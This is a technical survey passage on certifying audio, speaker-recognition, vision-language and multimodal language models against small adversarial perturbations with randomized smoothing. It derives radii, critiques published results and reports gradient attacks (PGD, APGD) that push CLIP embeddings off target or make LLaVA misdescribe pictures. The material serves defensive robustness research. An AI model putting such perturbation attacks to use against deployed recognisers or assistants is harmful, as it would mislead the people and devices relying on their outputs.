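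Digital audio complicates the proof because 16-bit files round every sample. Changing the volume twice rounds the samples twice, so the result differs slightly from a single change by the same total number of decibels. An error of half a rounding step in every sample of a one-second clip has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.002. Fischer and colleagues estimated that the total discrepancy stays below 0.005 and used ordinary smoothing to account for it. At each of 150 random volumes, they took a vote over 400 copies of the clip with noise added to the waveform, which made the answer at that volume robust to the rounding error. Each certificate took an average of 27 seconds to compute.

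The estimate of the rounding error makes the guarantee weaker than its stated 99% confidence. The bound of 0.005 held for only about 75% of recordings, and even for those it allowed a 5% chance of a larger error across the random volumes. The guarantee therefore applies to a new recording with a probability of about 75%. The estimate also covers only attacks of up to 3 dB, so it doesn't support the result at 4 dB.

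If a defender receives a recording only after an attacker has changed it, the defender must bound the rounding error for every original that could have produced the received file. Fischer and colleagues obtained a small bound for 92 of 100 altered clips. In the other eight, the increased volume had pushed many samples past ±1, and the file format had clipped them to that limit. Clipping discards the samples' original values, so the set of possible originals becomes very large and the bound becomes useless.

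A front end that scales every recording to the same RMS level, as in the pipeline of Park and colleagues, removes volume changes before they reach the network, apart from the effects of rounding and clipping. This is simpler than applying the theorem, which is more valuable for changes that no simple normalisation can undo.

### Time shift, speed, filtering and reverberation

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to more than ten image transformations in *TSS*. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. Brightness, contrast, translation and Gaussian blur are all resolvable, and smoothing over the transformation's parameter gives a certificate for each. They also found that the best noise distribution depends on the transformation. For blur, an exponential distribution works better than a normal one.

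Rotation and scaling are not resolvable on a pixel grid, because software has to interpolate between pixels and the errors don't cancel. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call these transformations differentially resolvable. They sample the parameter range and use a Lipschitz constant to bound the interpolation error between the sampled values. On ImageNet, their method certified 30.4% of images against any rotation of up to 30 degrees. *GSmooth* (2022) later extended the theory to more complex transformations that are not resolvable, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) added a numerical procedure for combinations of resolvable ones.

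There appears to be no published certificate of this kind for time shifts, speed changes, filtering or reverberation applied to audio. Based on the theory, some of these changes would probably be much easier to certify than others.

Certifying a model against time shifts by whole samples may not require smoothing. At 16 kHz, there are 3,201 possible shifts of up to 100 milliseconds in either direction, including no shift. Checking that a deterministic model gives the same answer on all of them proves that it is robust to these shifts for that recording, and the proof applies to the original model instead of a smoothed one. However, the check has to start from the clean recording, because a shift can discard samples. *Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026) tests speech classifiers with shifts that drop the samples pushed off one end and put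 zeros at the other. A defender who receives such a recording can't reconstruct the lost samples, just as they can't undo a volume change that caused clipping.

Changing a recording's speed is like scaling an image. Playing a recording 10% faster and then 10% faster again makes it 21% faster, so the logarithms of the factors add. However, each resampling introduces interpolation errors that a proof must bound. The healthcare tests draw the logarithm of the speed factor from a normal distribution, which is also a natural choice for a smoothing certificate, but they only measure accuracy on random draws and provide no guarantee for speeds between those drawn.

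The theorem of Fischer and colleagues should extend directly to an equaliser that multiplies fixed frequency bands by chosen gains, because the gains in decibels add up when it is applied twice. The extension would need one dimension per band and the same allowance for rounding. A low-pass filter with a Gaussian shape is the one-dimensional version of Gaussian blur. Most ordinary low-pass filters don't fit the theorem, because applying one twice gives a steeper cutoff than any single filter of the same type.

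Reverberation is harder to certify because playing a sound in one room and then playing the recording in another produces a mixture of echoes that usually matches no single room with a longer reverberation time. *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022) measured how reverberation, gain, and high-pass and low-pass filters affect the vectors that audio encoders produce, but only at selected settings. A developer could prove robustness to a fixed list of rooms by running the model once for each room, but the proof would not cover rooms outside the list.

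## Certifying the encoder: voices, images and shared features

To certify an encoder, the defender averages its output vectors over noisy copies instead of counting votes. Let $f$ be an encoder whose output always has length 1, and let $g(x)$ be the average of $f(x+\varepsilon)$ over normal noise with standard deviation σ. Then

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \;\approx\; 0.80\,\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

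The component of $f$ along any fixed direction lies between −1 and 1, and noise limits how fast the average of a bounded number can change.

A bound on a vector's movement only matters once something acts on the vector. In the simplest case, the system compares it with stored vectors and picks the nearest. Suppose the stored vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ also have length 1 and $g(x)$ is nearer to $c_1$. The points equally far from both form a flat boundary, and the distance from $g(x)$ to that boundary is

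$$m = \frac{\langle g(x),\, c_1 - c_2\rangle}{\|c_1 - c_2\|_2}.$$

As long as the vector moves by less than $m$, $c_1$ still ranks above $c_2$, which gives a radius of $1.25\,\sigma m$. Applying the bounded-score theorem to the score $\tfrac12(1+m)$ gives the slightly larger radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{m}{2}\right)$.

### Recognising a speaker

*Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov et al., 2024) applies the second radius to speaker identification, where a system decides which of its enrolled speakers is talking. To enrol someone, the system computes a voiceprint by averaging the embeddings of a few recordings and rescaling the result to length 1. It assigns each new recording to the speaker whose voiceprint is nearest. In the paper's theorem, $c_1$ is the nearest voiceprint to $g(x)$ and $c_2$ is the second nearest.

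In a comparison, this method improved marginally on Smoothed Embeddings, a 2022 method whose radius comes from the first, simpler bound. The improvement is probably small because the formulas give nearly equal radii when $m$ is small. At $m = 0.5$, the two radii are $0.67\sigma$ and $0.63\sigma$.

The algorithm cannot compute the average $g(x)$ exactly, so it uses confidence intervals. It draws two independent batches of noisy copies and averages the embeddings in each. Subtracting a voiceprint from both averages and taking the dot product of the results gives an unbiased estimate of the squared distance to that voiceprint. Squaring a single average's distance would overestimate it on average, because the sampling error would be squared too. Hoeffding's inequality turns each estimate into an interval. The algorithm adds copies until the intervals show which two voiceprints are nearest, and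 abstains if it reaches 100,000 copies first. If it does not abstain, it computes a lower bound on the score $\tfrac12(1+m)$ and uses that bound to calculate the radius.

The recordings came from VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity interviews. By default, the system had 1,118 enrolled speakers with five recordings each. The test clips were three seconds long and came from 118 speakers. The team tested two encoders with σ = 0.01. Without smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN, which takes a mel spectrogram, identified 95.0% of speakers, and Pyannote, which takes the raw waveform, identified 88.3%. Smoothing increased the equal error rate, a standard measure of mistakes in speaker verification, from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for Pyannote. The computation took about 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN and 30 with Pyannote.

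Korzh and colleagues plot certified accuracy but don't list the values. More noise extends the certified radii but lowers accuracy, as it does for images. Certification is harder with more enrolled speakers, though longer clips and more enrolment recordings help up to a point. At the default noise level, the curves cover radii up to roughly 0.004 to 0.006. The paper doesn't give the level of the recordings, but if a three-second clip has peaks of ±1 and an RMS level one-eighth of that, these radii correspond to an SNR of 77 to 73 dB.

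The geometry of the embeddings keeps the radii small. If noise had no effect on the encoder, $g(x)$ coincided with the right voiceprint, and the nearest rival were orthogonal to it, $m$ would be 0.71 and the radius would be $1.05\sigma$, or about 68 dB for the same clip. A unanimous vote over 100,000 copies would certify $3.81\sigma$. The bound on the average is weaker because it must hold even for an encoder whose output flips to the opposite direction, which is unlikely for a speaker encoder.

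Korzh and colleagues also found larger radii when they smoothed class probabilities. They defend the vector method by noting that it doesn't need such probabilities, but a vote doesn't need them either, because the defender can label each noisy copy with its nearest voiceprint and count the labels.

### Two gaps in the speaker certificate

The theorem checks only the second-nearest voiceprint, and the proof in the extended version by Korzh and colleagues rules out only a switch to that one. A change smaller than the certified radius can still switch the result to a third speaker. Suppose the voiceprints of speakers A, B and C lie on a circle at 0°, 10° and −75°. A flat boundary divides the possible recordings, and the encoder returns A's voiceprint on one side and C's on the other. For a given recording, 60% of noisy copies land on A's side. The average of the copies' voiceprints is 29° from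 A, 39° from B and 46° from C, so the theorem compares A with B and gives a radius of $0.59\sigma$. Yet a change of just over $0.25\sigma$ towards the boundary brings A's share below half, which makes C the nearest to the average.

The theorem as stated is therefore false when there are more than two speakers. An easy fix is to compute a radius for every rival and return the smallest, which needs no further runs of the encoder. With over a thousand unrelated speakers, most voiceprints are probably about equally far from each other, so the second-nearest one should usually give nearly the smallest radius. The published curves may then change little, but confirming this requires recomputing them.

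The stated confidence also needs correcting. The algorithm uses 1,119 confidence limits, one for the distance to each voiceprint and one for the score, and each may fail with probability α = 0.001. Korzh and colleagues give the total error probability as $1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}$ for $K$ speakers, which is 67% with their default settings. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so the true error rate is likely to be far lower, but a guarantee this weak is of little use. Lowering α to about one in a million brings the total back to 0.001 and widens the allowance for sampling error by only 39%.

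Speaker verification asks whether a recording belongs to one claimed person, and there is no second voiceprint to compare with. Korzh and colleagues conclude that their method cannot certify it. The bounded-score theorem can, if the system accepts a recording when $\langle g(x), c\rangle$ exceeds a threshold $t$. For an impostor whose similarity to the claimed voiceprint is $a < t$, the system keeps rejecting for every change smaller than

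$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+t}{2}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+a}{2}\right)\right).$$

With a similarity of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.4, the radius is $0.40\sigma$.

Each of these certificates applies to only one recording. A second recording of the same person has its own radius, which may be zero. The certificates also don't cover cloned voices, which differ from any recording of the real speaker by far more than a small added signal.

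### A new prompt for the same picture

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches pictures to text using the same rule of nearest vectors. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To sort pictures into classes, a user writes one prompt per class, such as "a picture of a ship", and CLIP assigns each picture to the prompt with the most similar vector. The user can change the classes by writing new prompts, but this creates a new classifier, and the old certificates don't apply to it.

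Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, looked for ways to avoid starting again. Their first method adapts a technique that other researchers had developed for compressed networks. The defender has already certified the picture with the old prompts, using perhaps 100,000 noisy copies, and knows a lower limit $\underline{p}$ on the winner's vote share. The defender then regenerates a smaller number of those copies, say 10,000, and counts how often the old and new prompts lead to different classes. If an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement is $\zeta$, the winner's share with the new prompts is at least $\underline{p} - \zeta$, and the radius is at least

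$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p} - \zeta).$$

Suppose $\underline{p}$ is 0.99 and the two sets of prompts disagree on 50 of the 10,000 copies. With α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on $\zeta$ is about 0.0076, and the radius shrinks from $2.33\sigma$ to $2.11\sigma$. With 500 disagreements, it shrinks to about $1.5\sigma$. The original technique relied on disagreement below 1%, which is realistic for a compressed copy of a network but not for a reworded prompt. If the radius shrinks too much, the defender has to certify from scratch. On ImageNet, this method ran at 0.94 to 1.68 times the speed of ordinary certification.

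The second method is simpler and much faster. The text prompt does not affect the image encoder, so the vectors of the noisy pictures stay the same when the prompt changes. Nirala and colleagues store these vectors and compare them with the new prompt's vector, without running the image encoder again. This made certification 46 times faster on ImageNet, but storing 100,000 vectors of 512 numbers takes about 200 megabytes per picture. The speedup applies only to pictures the defender has already processed, so it is most useful for testing many prompts on a fixed collection. The same method would work for speaker identification, where enrolling another person adds a voiceprint but leaves the stored embeddings of noisy recordings unchanged.

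Reusing the noise doesn't invalidate the certificate for a prompt that the user chose without looking at the noise. But one unlucky sample can produce false certificates for many similar prompts. If the user tries many prompts and keeps the one with the largest radius, the stated confidence no longer holds for that prompt's certificate.

Their third method replaces the stored vectors with random draws from a normal distribution fitted to them, and was 137 times faster than ordinary certification. Its radii are not proven, because nothing bounds the difference between the fitted distribution and the real one, and some were larger than those from real samples. Lowering the top class's share by 1% nearly always fixed this in the tests, but it isn't guaranteed to work on other pictures.

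Prompts can also make the certified radius larger. PromptSmooth (Hussein, Shamshad and co-authors, 2024), the prompt-level scheme that Jain and colleagues list in their survey, does this for medical images. It leaves the medical vision-language model unchanged and learns prompt vectors that help it classify noisy images. A fixed prompt becomes part of the base model, so the smoothing theorem applies. The proof needs more care if the defender fits the prompt separately to each incoming image, because an attacker who alters the image also alters the prompt, and the vote counted with the original prompt gives no guarantee for the new one.

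### A lower limit on cosine similarity

Each certificate so far has concerned one decision. In *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify that an attacked picture's vector still points in roughly its original direction, regardless of what a later stage does with it. They measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In the first version of the paper, they fixed the noise at σ = 1 and presented the method mainly as a defence for multimodal language models. In the latest version, they allow any σ, add certificates for classification and caption retrieval, and acknowledge that the guarantee may not extend to open-ended text.

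The derivation takes four steps. Fix the clean picture $x$ and give every other input $u$ the score

$$s(u) = \tfrac12\left(1 + \langle f(u), f(x)\rangle\right),$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Let $S$ be the average score over noisy copies of $x$. By the bounded-score theorem, the average score over noisy copies of an attacked picture $x'$, at most $\epsilon$ away from $x$, is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \epsilon/\sigma)$. That average also equals $\tfrac12(1 + \langle g(x'), f(x)\rangle)$, because averaging the similarities is the same as taking the similarity of the average. Finally, $g(x')$ has length at most 1, so dividing by its length to get a cosine can only increase a positive value. Therefore

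$$\cos\left(g(x'), f(x)\right) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

(The last step fails when the right-hand side is negative, but such a bound would be of no use anyway.)

Suppose $S = 0.95$, so noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.90 to the clean picture. For an attack of size $\epsilon = \sigma$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) - 1 \approx 0.645$ and $\Phi(0.645) \approx 0.74$, so the certificate guarantees a similarity of at least about 0.48.

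Xia and colleagues count a picture as protected as long as the guaranteed similarity stays above 0.5. The radius is then $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(S) - 0.674)$, or $0.97\sigma$ in the example. To raise $S$ without retraining the encoder, they place a small denoising network in front of it and a correcting network behind it. They tested CLIP and two similar models, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, on 2,500 ImageNet pictures from 50 classes, using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. The table gives their certified results at σ = 0.5.

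| Encoder | Average radius, unaided | Average radius, with both networks | Protected at 0.25 | at 0.375 | at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 72.0% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 85.6% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% |

The added networks provide most of the certified robustness. Even so, for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 is too small to cover a change of even half a grey level in every value.

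These figures also do not seem to account for sampling error. Xia and colleagues say they use a lower confidence limit on the vote share for their baseline, ordinary smoothing, but for their own method they describe only the estimated $S$. A confidence limit from Hoeffding's inequality with α = 0.001 would reduce the radius in the example from $0.97\sigma$ to $0.81\sigma$, and no picture could have a radius above $1.41\sigma$. At σ = 0.25 that maximum is 0.352, yet the paper lists 10.4% of pictures as certified at 0.375 for SigLIP 2. Some of these might still be certified with a sharper inequality. Without any confidence limit, the figures are estimates of what the theorem would certify if $S$ were known exactly.

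### From similarity to a class or a caption

A lower limit on similarity becomes a certificate for a decision when that decision also depends on cosine similarity. If the clean vector lies at distance $m$ from the boundary with a rival, a vector on that boundary can have a cosine of at most $\gamma = \sqrt{1 - m^2}$ with the clean one. A guaranteed similarity above $\gamma$ therefore keeps the attacked vector on the right side. Xia and colleagues take the largest $\gamma$ over all rivals, so their theorem doesn't have the gap in the speaker certificate. The radius is

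$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)\right).$$

This formula certifies the same decision as the speaker formula of Korzh and colleagues, once the latter is corrected to include every rival. Suppose two stored vectors are at right angles and the clean embedding equals the correct one. At $S$ = 0.95, the formula above gives $0.59\sigma$, and the speaker formula gives $0.91\sigma$ if the noise shortens the average vector without turning it. At $S$ = 0.999, the formula above gives the larger value, $2.04\sigma$, and the speaker formula gives about $1.05\sigma$. A defender could compute both from the same noisy copies and use the larger, after dividing the allowed failure probability between them.

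On the 50 ImageNet classes at σ = 0.5, the paper reports nearly the same certified accuracy as a vote.

| Encoder and method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, similarity bound | 95.9% | 72.6% | 50.0% | 0.82 |
| CLIP, vote | 95.6% | 73.3% | 53.0% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2, similarity bound | 97.7% | 81.3% | 64.0% | 1.14 |
| SigLIP 2, vote | 97.6% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 1.23 |

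These radii are about twice those for keeping the similarity above 0.5. Xia and colleagues' explanation, that a vector can move a long way without crossing into another class, can't be complete. With 50 classes spread as evenly as possible, $\gamma$ is about 0.70, so keeping the class requires a higher similarity than 0.5, and the same $S$ would give a smaller radius. $S$ must therefore be higher in this test, probably because the classifier includes a layer trained on these 50 classes, which would pull noisy vectors of the same class together. In that case, the certificate covers the output of that layer and not the general-purpose embedding.

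The missing allowance for sampling error matters more here. With 10,000 samples, a valid lower bound on $S$ at α = 0.001 cannot exceed 0.9993. If the classes are evenly spread, the largest possible radius is therefore 1.08, below the average of 1.14 reported for SigLIP 2.

Retrieval is harder because captions resemble each other. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the picture, a rival caption has 0.25, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, then $m$ is only 0.065, and the radius is positive only if $S$ exceeds 0.9989. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Xia and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 with σ = 0.25 retrieved a correct caption first for 67.7% of pictures, with 27.3% certified at radius 0.125 and 16.0% at 0.5.

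The last figure is hard to believe. At the same noise level, no ImageNet picture was certified to keep a similarity of 0.5 at that radius, and keeping the top caption among thousands is a stricter requirement. Even with a perfectly stable embedding and 10,000 samples, $m$ would have to be at least 0.64. Differences between the photographs could explain some of the discrepancy, but the retrieval results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

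### The same encoders under attack

Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected encoders with full access to their weights. An attack counts as successful if it pushes the similarity to the clean vector below 0.5. The table shows the share of pictures that survived at σ = 0.5. PGD is a standard gradient attack, and APGD is a version that adapts its step size.

| Encoder and attack | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
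|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, PGD | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 79.8% | 34.2% |
| CLIP, APGD | 100% | 98.0% | 58.2% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| SigLIP 2, APGD | 100% | 97.0% | 45.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

At size 8, the same CLIP encoder looks robust against PGD but almost defenceless against APGD. For a typical picture, CLIP's certified radius is a little under 0.5 and the smallest successful attack is between 4 and 8, so the true radius lies somewhere in that roughly tenfold range.

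The corresponding test of classification is less informative because the attack pushed vectors away from their clean positions but not towards any wrong class. CLIP's accuracy under APGD was 86.8% at size 0.5 and 86.2% at size 16, even though nearly every vector at size 16 had lost its similarity to the clean one. An attack on the class scores would probably reduce accuracy much more.

The smoothed encoder greatly improved the resistance to attack of LLaVA-1.5, a complete, open multimodal language model with seven billion parameters. Under an attack meant to make it describe something other than the picture, the undefended model captioned 1% of pictures acceptably, and the attack succeeded on 94%. With the smoothed encoder, the figures were 65% and 6%. When LLaVA had to name the object in a picture, the smoothed encoder raised accuracy under the same attack from 3.8% to 87.2%.

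The theorem does not certify these results. The attacker could change every pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, which for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels allows a change with an ℓ2 size of up to 24. The average certified radius for CLIP at the noise level in these tests, σ = 0.25, is 0.267, about 90 times smaller. At a distance of 24, the theorem guarantees only a similarity of at least −1, which is true of any two vectors. The tests also used the attacks in their original configurations, and attacks adapted to the smoothing might do better. When the limit doubled to 32 grey levels, accuracy in naming objects fell to 35.2%.

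### From a certified vector to a written answer

The certified guarantees cover the global image embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole picture. LLaVA's language model instead takes in a sequence of several hundred vectors, one for each patch. Two patch vectors can move in opposite directions and leave the average of all patch vectors unchanged, so a certificate for a summary vector doesn't limit how much the vectors in the sequence can change.

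A defender could join the sequence into one long vector and certify that, but the guarantee would be weak for any particular part of the input. The three-second recording from the first section becomes about 75 vectors. Suppose all the vectors, including any replacements, have the same length. If an attacker replaces $k$ of them with vectors at right angles to the originals, the cosine similarity between the original and altered joined vectors is $1 - k/75$. With a guaranteed similarity of 0.48, the attacker could therefore replace 39 of the 75, which is more than a second and a half of sound. Replacing one word might be enough to reverse the meaning of a request, and the similarity could still be above 0.9.

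To close the gap, the defender needs a bound on the language model as well. Suppose it always picks the token with the highest score, and let $m_t$ be the lead of the winning token over its best rival at step $t$ of the clean reply. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for these leads, valid for every vector sequence that the attacker can cause. If the first proof limits the movement of the sequence to $\eta$, the reply stays the same, word for word, whenever

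$$L\,\eta < \min_t m_t.$$

If the first token is unchanged, the second step starts from the same text, and so on to the end. The least certain token in the reply determines the result. A similarity of 0.48 between two vectors of length 1 allows a movement of $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.48} \approx 1.02$. If the smallest lead is 2, $L$ would have to be below 1.96. The known Lipschitz bounds for attention are far too loose to prove that $L$ is this small for a language model with billions of parameters.

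Smoothing the language model separately, by adding noise to its input vectors, would avoid the Lipschitz constant. But covering a movement of 1.02 with a unanimous vote of 10,000 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 in every coordinate. For a vector of 1,280 numbers and length 1, that noise is about 11 times as long as the vector.

The deployed system would also have to use the same average as the proof. For LLaVA, Xia and colleagues average only eight noisy copies, which raises the time per picture from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. With $S$ = 0.95, an average of eight vectors typically differs from the true average by up to 0.15, and a proof about the written answer would have to add this error to the movement the attacker causes.

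## Certifying generated text: transcripts and answers

Randomized smoothing needs one output to win the vote clearly, which rarely happens with generated text. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes "Lock the front door and turn off the kitchen light" and gets each of the ten words right on 90% of noisy copies, with independent errors. It gets all ten right on only 35% of copies. If every distinct sentence counts as a class, the correct transcript still gets the most votes, but its share is below one half, so the simple formula $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ certifies nothing.

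The formula that includes the runner-up does better. If each word has one usual mishearing, the most frequent wrong transcript gets 3.9% of the vote, and the radius is $0.69\sigma$. But this formula stops working for longer texts. In a 75-word message with the same accuracy per word, the correct transcript would appear about 4 times in 10,000 copies, too few to distinguish it reliably from wrong transcripts.

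Smoothing has trouble with generated text because equivalent answers split the vote. "That's a blackbird" and "It sounds like a blackbird" answer the bird question equally well, but they count as separate classes, so each gets a smaller share. Seferis and colleagues attribute the problem to the number of classes, which is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. But a huge number of classes does no harm by itself, because the smoothing theorem uses only the shares of the most common class and the runner-up.

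### Voting one token at a time

A defender could take a separate vote on each token. The first step is to fix a reply, using a small sample of noisy copies. The defender then gives the model fresh noisy copies together with that fixed reply and records which token the model would choose at each position, given the reply's earlier tokens. A transformer computes all positions in one pass, so this takes less time than writing a new reply for every copy. If $p_t$ is the share of copies that agree with the reply at position $t$, the whole reply stays the same for every change smaller than

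$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\min_t p_t\right).$$

For the ten-word command, with one token per word and 90% agreement at each position, the radius is $1.28\sigma$, nearly twice the radius from voting on whole sentences. The certificate covers a system that chooses every token by majority vote, not the original model.

*Towards Certification of Poisoning Robustness for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which concerns attackers who tamper with training data, warns that changing one token alters the distribution of all the tokens after it. If the aim is to keep the entire reply identical, fixing the earlier tokens solves this problem because each vote then starts from the same text. The failure probability has to cover every position, but this reduces the radius only slightly. For 50 tokens and 10,000 copies, dividing $\alpha = 0.001$ equally among the positions lowers the largest possible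 radius from $3.20\sigma$ to $3.07\sigma$.

Variation in wording is a bigger problem. If the model begins its reply with "That" for 51% of noisy copies and "It" for 49%, the certified radius for the whole reply is at most $0.025\sigma$, even if every reply names the right bird. A transcript leaves less choice of wording, so this kind of vote suits speech recognition better than conversation.

### A limit on how far the output can move

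*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) proves a limit on how far the output can move, rather than proving that it stays identical. The method works for any output with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including images, sets and text. For transcripts, the distance could be the minimum number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs from noisy copies. For the original recording, this centre is $y$, and a share $p$ of the noisy outputs lies within distance $\rho$ of it. Each output either lies within that distance or does not, so the ordinary smoothing theorem applies. If the recording changes by less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, more than half of the noisy outputs still lie within $\rho$ of $y$.

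The altered recording has its own centre $y'$. The ball around $y'$ is the smallest one available, so its radius is at most $\rho$. One ball holds more than half of the outputs and the other at least half, so they share an output $z$. Since $z$ is within $\rho$ of both $y$ and $y'$, the distance between $y$ and $y'$ is at most $2\rho$ by the triangle inequality.

Finding the exact centre among all possible sentences is impractical. A system can instead choose the sampled transcript that is closest to half of the others, but its ball may be twice as large, which raises the limit to $3\rho$. Ignoring sampling error, the ten-word command would have these guarantees.

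| Errors allowed, ρ | Share of noisy transcripts | Certified radius | Largest movement of the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 35% | none | – |
| 1 word | 74% | 0.63σ | 3 words |
| 2 words | 93% | 1.47σ | 6 words |
| 3 words | 99% | 2.23σ | 9 words |

Replacing two words turns the command into "Unlock the front door and turn on the kitchen light," so even the tightest of these limits allows the opposite command. The number of words changed is a poor measure of the change in meaning. A distance that put "lock" and "unlock" far apart would help, provided it still obeyed the triangle inequality. The method is more useful when a small change in the output is harmless, as when the box around an object in a picture shifts slightly.

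### Aligning transcripts and voting on words

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) uses ROVER, a 1997 program designed to merge the outputs of different speech recognisers, to combine noisy transcripts. ROVER aligns the transcripts so that matching words share a slot, allows a slot to be empty, and takes a vote in each slot.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
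|---|---|---|---|---|
| First noisy copy | lock | the | front | floor |
| Second noisy copy | lock | – | front | door |
| Third noisy copy | block | the | front | door |
| Result | lock | the | front | door |

All three transcripts contain errors, but the result is correct. Without the alignment, the word missing from the second transcript would shift "front" and "door" one place to the left, and they would count as errors.

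Olivier and Raj also put speech enhancement in front of the recogniser to remove noise, as denoisers do for image classifiers. They then adapted strong attacks to their defence, including one that shapes the added sound so that the speech masks it. Their strongest system withstood every attack that used inaudible noise and failed only under very high distortion. These results cover only the attacks they tried and don't provide a certified radius.

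The paper gives the defence's noise level, σ, as 0.1 and 0.2 in one passage but as 0.01 and 0.02 in the tables. The tables are probably right. For a recording with peaks at ±1 and an RMS level one-eighth of that, the tables' values put the noise 22 and 16 dB below the speech. The larger values would put it 2 dB below the speech and 4 dB above it, which would ruin most transcripts.

In an appendix, Olivier and Raj prove that such a system can be certified, but call doing so "computationally infeasible". One difficulty is that ROVER combines the transcripts of a batch of noisy copies, while the smoothing theorem counts outputs from single copies. A word's slot depends on the other transcripts, so the votes within a slot are not independent.

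A defender can get around this by treating the entire batch as one input. With $N$ copies per batch, the attacker's change appears $N$ times, and the Euclidean length of the combined change is $\sqrt{N}$ times as large. If a share $p$ of batches produces the same transcript, the certified radius is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For a ten-second recording at the level above, with $\sigma = 0.02$ and 16 copies per batch, running 10,000 batches requires 160,000 transcriptions, or about 44 hours at one per second. If every batch agreed, the certificate would cover changes about 70 dB below the speech. The radius is so small partly because the proof has to allow for a batch procedure that averages the noisy recordings and cancels most of the noise. ROVER uses only the transcripts, so the true radius may be much larger.

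A neural audio codec, which compresses sound into discrete codes, is another way to clean up an altered recording. *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* tests this against gradient-based attacks on speech recognisers. Coarse codes suppress the attacker's signal but lose some speech, while fine codes preserve both. These results are also measurements rather than certificates, although a codec could be part of a smoothed system.

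### Betting on single words

Some useful questions about a transcript can be answered without alignment. Suppose a phone unlocks the door only if most noisy transcripts contain the word "unlock". Each transcript either contains the word or doesn't, so the ordinary theorem applies. If the word is absent from 99% of noisy transcripts, no change smaller than $2.33\sigma$ can make the phone unlock the door.

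Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of questions in *What Was That Again?*: whether a word belongs in the transcript, and whether an adversarial alternative can be excluded. Their system then runs a tournament to select the final sequence. Across four recogniser designs, it reduced the word error rate by up to 55% in relative terms. Its confidence also better predicted how many errors a transcript contained.

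The paper's subtitle is *Certified Robustness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, but its abstract describes the mechanism as "certification-inspired" and does not state how large a change the guarantee covers. Based on that description, the method uses the statistics of certification without proving a radius. A word can appear reliably in transcripts of noisy copies of a recording and still disappear after a small deliberate change, unless a theorem rules this out.

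The statistical test works like a series of bets, and the tester's running total is called "wealth". To show that a word appears in more than half of noisy transcripts, the tester starts with one unit of money and bets at even odds that each new transcript will contain the word. If the true share is one half or less, the tester can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 0.001. A tester who stakes everything each time reaches 1,024 units after ten transcripts in a row that contain the word. A single transcript without it would wipe out the stake, so testers bet more cautiously in practice.

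A sequential test lets the defender check the evidence after every copy and stop as soon as it is sufficient. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026) apply a sequential test to image certificates, using a small model to predict a good starting point for each image. They report using 20 times fewer samples than traditional methods.

Ten agreeing transcripts show that the word has a majority, but they certify a radius of only $0.003\sigma$. Testing for a share above 90% would give a radius of $1.28\sigma$. At fair odds for that test, each success increases the tester's wealth by 11%, so the tester needs 66 agreeing transcripts in a row. A test for individual words could yield a real certificate with a modest number of runs if the noise had a known normal distribution and the defender stated the radius that follows from the proven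 share.

### Letting a judge sort the answers

For conversation, the most practical approach is to classify each reply before counting. Seferis and colleagues do this in three ways. For a robot, the classes can be a fixed list of commands, such as opening the gripper or moving forward. A judge can also label replies as harmful or harmless, or group replies with the same meaning, so that both ways of naming the blackbird count together.

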